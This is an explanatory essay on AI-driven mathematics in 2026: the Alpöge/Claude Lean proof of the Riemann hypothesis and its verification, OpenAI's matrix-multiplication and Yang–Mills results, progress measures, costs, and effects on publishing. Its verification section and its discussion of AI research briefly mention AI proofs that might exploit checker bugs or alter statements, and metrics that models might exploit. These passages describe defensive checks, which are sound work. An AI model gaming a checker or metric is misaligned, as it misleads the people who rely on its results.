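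Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n makes the job eight times as long. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, at which doubling n makes the job about 4.8 times as long. Outside researchers have since proved this result again. On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, by Andreas Maier (2026), reports that the exponent has also been formalized in Lean. The exponent describes very large matrices, so the new method may not speed up the multiplications that computers do every day.

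The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure theory, without matter, exists in four dimensions.

A proof checker can't decide whether a formal definition describes what physicists mean by a quantum field theory, so a committee of five outside experts examined the work and accepted it in November. They also said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The result is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above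 zero (the "mass gap"), is still open.

### The Riemann hypothesis: what it says

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The function extends to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single line.

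The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, the integral of 1/log t, estimates how many primes there are up to x. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most about (√x · log x) / (8π). For x equal to one trillion, that is an error of at most about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion. Thousands of published theorems assume the hypothesis, so its proof made them all unconditional.

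### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive. The archive proves the hypothesis, and also the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …

The note dates the work from October 6 to November 16, about six weeks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the note's account of the mathematics. The work started from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The method shows that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but vanishes many times over at each solution. If the polynomial has degree 100 and vanishes ten times over at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

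For ordinary whole numbers, nobody knew what "vanishing many times over" should mean. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. The chain gets longer as the proof includes more primes. Tao's first impression was that the argument uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and symmetry.

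Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude's work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work with Claude and OpenAI's single prompts in October. But his contribution seems to have shrunk as the work went on. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). He also admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. He had Claude draft a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it.

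It is hard to say what the proof shows about AI working alone, because a specialist chose the approach and kept the model on it, and nobody has repeated the work without a specialist. But the main idea came from the model, and Alpöge could not have supplied the parts he doesn't yet understand.

### Checking 17 million lines

The archive has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Nobody could read it, so checking the proof depended entirely on software. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker.

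The statement was the easy part, since Mathlib already had one:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement is that every complex zero of the zeta function, other than −2, −4, −6, … and 1, has real part 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean still has to assign it a value.

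On November 21, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's questions in turn. The table combines its checks with those Maier describes.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's statement | A formal statement that means something else |
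| Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof | Broken code, or a result that only its author can reproduce |
| Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's | A quietly altered definition or statement |
| Lean listed the axioms, and found only its three standard ones | A hidden `sorry` or an invented assumption |
| Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof | A bug in any one checker |
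| Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof | A flaw in Lean's logic itself |
| The checkers worked on an inert export, not the original code | Malicious code that interferes with the checking |

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled and that an independent checker, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. His checks also covered the four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions. The two proofs that the checkers are sound assume ordinary set theory, as nearly all of mathematics does.

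The size of the proof caused some trouble. Maier notes that on the morning of November 22 a few of the longest runs still hadn't finished, including the full Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, solved that problem by posting a shorter, rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact version. After five hours, it confirmed the five statements, and all six of its checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result on two other machines.

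The short version is about 1/220 the length of the original and not much longer than Gauss's code for sphere packing in eight dimensions. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, which is encouraging for anyone trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein has started writing a guide with three AI models, in the style of classical number theory. By November 22 it had 265 pages and still took thirteen hypotheses from the Lean development without proving them.

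On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it and told Vakil.

### What AI had not solved

Yam News reported that four prize problems were wholly or partly open in late November 2026: P versus NP, the mass gap, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI had published partial results on the last two.

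Most lesser-known problems also remained unsolved. On FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open problems on which GPT-6 Astra had scored 3 percent, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with a larger budget, which raised the total solved to five. Four of the solutions cost more than the original limit of $300, so the extra money helped, but 63 problems remained open. Two of the solutions came in only one of three attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. They also point out that the benchmark tests only whether AI can solve problems, while Erdős was just as admired for posing them.

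Work on elliptic curves shows another kind of limit, since AI made a search more productive without replacing the idea behind it. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a line through two of its points with rational coordinates leads to a third. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to reach all the others this way. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

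## How fast mathematics moved and what set the pace

AI improved at mathematics slowly at first and then very quickly. The silver-medal score came four years after OpenAI's first neural prover, gold came a year later, and the first perfect scores came a year after that. About two months later, AI agents had a proof for a Millennium Prize problem.

| Date | What AI systems achieved | What people contributed |
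|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-f proves 56% of a test set of Metamath theorems | Formal statements and 38,000 example proofs |
| 2022 | OpenAI's Lean prover solves two problems adapted from the IMO | Formal statements |
| July 2024 | 28 points at the IMO | Translation into Lean |
| July 2025 | 35 points at the IMO, in prose | General hints, in Google's case |
| January 2026 | First open Erdős problem solved with little help | Passing arguments from one system to another |
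| July 2026 | 42 points at the IMO | No help allowed during the contest |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes blow-up, with a force | Years of earlier work on the method |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Guidance from an expert number theorist |

AI solved an open Erdős problem six months before any system got full marks at the IMO, because a neglected research problem can be easier than a hard contest problem. The maximum IMO score is 42, so IMO scores can't measure any improvement after July 2026. The last two results relied heavily on experts, so they measure what people and AI could do together.

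### Measuring progress in minutes

Alexander Wei of OpenAI suggested another measure, the time very good human solvers need for the problems a model can handle. His 2025 announcement, reproduced in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, gives about 0.1 minutes for a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO.

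Going from 0.1 to 100 minutes is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. Wei told Scientific American that his team had still been thinking about grade-school problems 18 to 24 months earlier. Noam Brown, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, recalled that AI labs were using GSM8K in their model releases in 2024. Ten doublings in 18 to 24 months is one about every two months.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has a more careful version of this measure. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues there define a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports doubling times of two to six months for a group of tests that included math contests, science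 questions and programming. Wei's series is therefore at the fast end of what METR found.

Wei guessed that a piece of research takes 1,500 hours, which is about ten doublings beyond the IMO. Extending the series, AI would reach that level in roughly March 2027 at one doubling every two months, or in 2031 at one every seven months. OpenAI released hundreds of research results in October 2026, earlier than either date, but its model made progress on only about one in eleven of the problems it attempted, whereas METR's measure requires success on half.

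The main weakness is how problem length is measured. Wei divided the four and a half hours of an IMO session by its three problems, so the figure of 90 minutes per problem is the time the rules allow. It is the same for the easiest and hardest problems of 2025, although Evan Chen rated their difficulty 5 and 50.

Models also didn't master the shorter tasks first. OpenAI's o3 solved a quarter of FrontierMath, whose typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Its public version later earned only 22 percent on the USAMO, where contestants have 90 minutes per problem. Having to write a proof instead of just a final answer evidently mattered more than a few extra hours of human working time.

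Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If mathematics is similar, moving from AIME to the IMO was a bigger advance than moving from MATH to AIME.

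Wei's series describes fairly well how quickly models improved up to July 2025, but it is a poor guide to what came next, because nobody knows how long an open problem would take a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How many years of human work?

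The compression argument predicts about ten years of ordinary progress in one year. Testing this for new mathematics requires estimating how many years of ordinary progress a set of theorems represents, and mathematicians have no agreed method for doing so.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a rare case in which progress has a number. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, lists the records. Google DeepMind used an AI-based optimizer to lower the exponent to 2.371177 in August 2026, and that record lasted about two months. OpenAI's method then lowered it to 2.25, a drop of about 0.121. The number of years this drop represents depends on which period of human work one compares it with:

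| Period | Fall in the exponent | Time needed for a drop of 0.121 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1990 | 2.807 to 2.376 | 6 years |
| 1990 to 2024 | 2.376 to 2.3713 | Nearly 900 years |

The same list of records shows both how fast mathematics moved and what set the pace. Maier reports that OpenAI's November paper proves a matching lower bound, so 2.25 is the exact exponent. Because the exponent can't fall any further, it can't be used to measure further progress.

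Another approach is to count results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems in its October release, or about 234. At Wei's 1,500 hours each, these would take one person about 175 years, working 2,000 hours a year. But this counts a minor lemma the same as the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove the conjecture.

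Adding up results can also count the same progress twice. One of the October papers showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented if true, but also quoted a reader who found "nothing much" original in it. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave a much stronger result that implies the earlier one.

A list of important problems that people chose in advance avoids some of these difficulties. The October results include 90 of a "top 500" list of open problems, but AI models compiled that ranking. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium problems in 2000. In the next 26 years, people solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In less than three months of 2026, people and AI settled two more and half of another. One solution in 26 years is far too little to establish a normal rate, and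 seven problems can't represent all of mathematics. Still, the Millennium problems are probably the clearest evidence that important results arrived much faster than before, because the institute chose them before anyone could know which ones AI would solve.

Mathematics produces new questions and fields as well as solved problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel agrees that inventing topology or group theory matters more to mathematics than settling a long list of conjectures. By that standard, AI's output in 2026 would look much smaller.

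Patel also writes that progress has favored the parts of mathematics that are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. That was less true in October. Leech and colleagues count 372 results for that month, of which only 78 were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement.

### People become the limit

By autumn 2026, institutions that rely on people to read mathematics were trying to receive less of it. On October 1, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (arXiv, 2026) calls a stopgap. Monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Even with the cap, submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep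 rising despite author cap* (2026).

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced a harder problem because many of its submissions might be important. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions become public under their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

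These figures show that more papers are competing for the same readers. They don't measure how much mathematics has advanced, since a person can use AI to write a thin paper as easily as a good one. STOC's video requirement suggests that its committee no longer takes a correct paper as evidence that its authors understand it. Some theory faculty have made a similar proposal for hiring, which Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). They advise committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

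The proofs are often hard to follow. The day after OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs yet. He quotes his wife, Moshkovitz, on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It had irrelevant citations, and its essential claims were spread all over. The proof relied on a strange new code, which she called "some alien craziness", though she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

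Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared on Hexagon, a new preprint server that labels papers by how much of them people understand, with the label "some parts". Torres reports that Terence Tao similarly ranked three results announced on November 20 by how well people understood them. The best understood was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The Navier–Stokes proof was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Aaronson expected it to take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof.

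Mathematicians have absorbed some AI results within days. On October 5, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gave faster algorithms for two standard problems by simplifying and strengthening a proof by an internal Anthropic model. Nine days later, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave an easier argument for slightly weaker bounds. Another paper from that month, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026), removed one of the main tools and extended the result to related problems. It probably helped that the original proof modified known methods and that two experts had already rewritten it.

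AI has sometimes built on its own results before people understood them. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two new theorems from the same release that no one had confirmed. Building on results that people haven't had time to check makes production faster, but an error in one paper can spread to papers that depend on it.

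In its October announcement, OpenAI also promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major results produced by AI.

### Chips, prices and people

Several things improved at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Improvements after pretraining, such as better prompts and ways of selecting answers, may add another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing computing power more than 30-fold a year. If the trends held, that would be about 900-fold over the two years between the silver medal and full marks.

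Models also spent longer on each problem. Brown noted that o1 thought for seconds and the IMO model for hours. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the IMO model, told Scientific American that the extra thinking time gave surprising gains.

Falling prices made this affordable. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost per question of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

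Low prices matter especially in mathematics because they let a developer pay for many failed attempts. A person who spent a year on each attempt could never work this way. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each successful result in OpenAI's October release took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model attempted nearly eleven problems for each one it made progress on, so if each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total cost per success was about $1,100 to $11,000.

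Automated checking made failed proof attempts useful for training. Lean could score millions of attempts, and AI graders later did something similar for proofs written in prose. Without these checks, the same computing power would have produced far more proofs than anyone could sort through.

These prices exclude the experts' work. Volunteers built Mathlib before most of the systems that depend on it existed. Specialists translated problems for AlphaProof and marked proofs to train DeepSeek's grader, and Wei graded his own model's test proofs by hand. Levent Alpöge guided Claude through the Riemann proof. Human labor seems to have moved from writing proofs to preparing the tools and choosing the approach.

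Investment paid for both the chips and the experts, and AI companies have a reason beyond mathematics itself to fund work on it. Patel describes the hundreds of October results as side projects to promote future models. He also reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used internal coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

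Earlier results show that neither computing power nor better methods alone explains all the progress since 2024. An enormous increase in computing power per problem only about doubled AlphaProof's Putnam score, so more search alone could hardly have produced that progress. Open provers built on modest budgets improved much more slowly than commercial ones, so better methods weren't enough either.

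### Experiments on chips

AI mathematics has arguably always depended on experiments in data centers, although mathematics is supposed to be fast because it needs no laboratory. To learn whether a new reward works, a developer must train a model with it, and chips are scarce. AlphaProof's training alone used the equivalent of thousands of chips for weeks, not counting any failed trial runs.

The objection is right about building a mathematical AI system but applies much less to using one, because a trained model can attempt thousands of problems without another training run. A single study of how AI models improve can cost as much as proving many theorems. Patel, discussing objections to his forecast, recalls spending up to about $100,000 on chips to compare training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. That amount would have paid for the successful attempts at 100 or more of OpenAI's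 October results.

The two kinds of work can therefore move at different speeds. An existing model can produce a burst of theorems in a few weeks, as happened in October. But the yearly jumps in IMO scores needed new models, which depend on experiments that take time and chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the bursts might continue while the jumps became smaller. The record since 2020 doesn't show whether this would happen, because computing power grew throughout.

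### Will AI research go the same way?

Patel expects the same acceleration in AI research. In November 2026, he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel says AI is already very persistent and can combine ideas from many fields to solve a well-defined problem. He thinks solving problems this way misses much of what matters in mathematics, where the aim is to extend human understanding. AI companies mostly want methods that work, he argues, so trying thousands of ideas would be more valuable to them than to mathematicians. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier than they did.

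For this to work, AI research needs a check like Lean's. Patel's suggested measures include how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't exploit is most of the job. Experience in mathematics partly supports her objection. Training on final answers raised AIME scores, but models still confidently presented bad proofs, and developers needed much better graders to fix that.

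There is already some evidence of acceleration. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That is a large effect, but far smaller than forecast.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the next step will follow so quickly. In his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Patel, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a 20-fold acceleration in the next three years. AI researchers would make perhaps ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world much more efficiently. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate the whole research process in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate a lot.

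The mathematical record supports Patel's claims about AI's ability more than his claims about speed. Many people had doubted that language models could make original discoveries, and those doubts now look weak. But mathematics provides no example of AI improving itself many times over without more chips, the process Erdil doubts.

### Is mathematics a special case?

Machines can check answers in mathematics more reliably than in almost any other field, so mathematics might be the most favorable field for AI and a poor guide to the others. Commenters on Wei's gold-medal announcement argued about this in 2025. One thought the result showed little about real-world work, because a proof is easy to check in principle once someone translates it into a formal language. Another replied that proofs in prose were still much harder to grade than numerical answers.

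Results in theoretical physics suggest that the advantage extends beyond formal proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, for an average of under $3 each. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Still, every problem was well defined and had a definite final answer, so the test didn't measure whether the model could choose a question worth studying or find out whether a theory describes nature.

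Software is a more mixed case. A computer can run a program's tests, but code that passes them isn't necessarily good. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets a high standard by measuring whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026 but far below the near-perfect scores that models reached on FrontierMath.

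The gap seems larger for messy work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's measure of task length. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Different tasks and ways of measuring success could explain some of the difference.

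Mathematics probably moved fast partly because its problems depend less on context than most jobs do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model's abilities to those of a new employee or remote contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of someone long in the job. The statement of a mathematical problem can contain everything a solver needs to know, while few tasks in a company or a hospital are described so completely. The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is four lines long.

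Economics gives another reason why the same AI model could speed up some fields much more than others. In Jones's model, a small improvement in research machines speeds up a field in proportion to the share of its budget already spent on machines. If that share is 20 percent, making the machines 10 percent better raises the rate of progress by about 2 percent. The effect grows as machines take over more tasks.

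AI progress in mathematics seems a reasonable guide to progress in other fields where problems are well defined and answers can be checked quickly and reliably. These include parts of physics, computer science and perhaps AI research, but not any field where the answer depends on a slow experiment or on what people want.

### What a smaller exponent is worth

Even in mathematics and computer science, a major theorem may have no immediate use. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For n numbers, this can be done in about n² steps, and researchers widely believed that no method could have a lower exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that some 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster method for one gives a faster method for all.

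Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For theorists, this overturned a standard assumption. For a programmer, the saving is a factor of

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008.

For a list of a billion numbers, the speedup factor is about 1.017, or 1.6 percent fewer steps, even if each step of the new method takes no more computation than before. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. For the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), which asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, the exponent in the running time fell from 3 to 2.9995.

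Some of OpenAI's improvements are even smaller. The time needed to multiply two n-digit numbers had been proportional to n log n. The record-keeping site Big O Speedrun lists a new method that lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a similar limitation. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, asked ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's algorithm and learned that it tries every possibility unless the problem has more than 10 to the power of 10²⁵ variables. Lance Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods already used in practice.

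In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results, but he thought it was a mistake to dismiss them for that reason. He expected some of their ideas to lead to useful applications once mathematicians understood them, unless people were happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.
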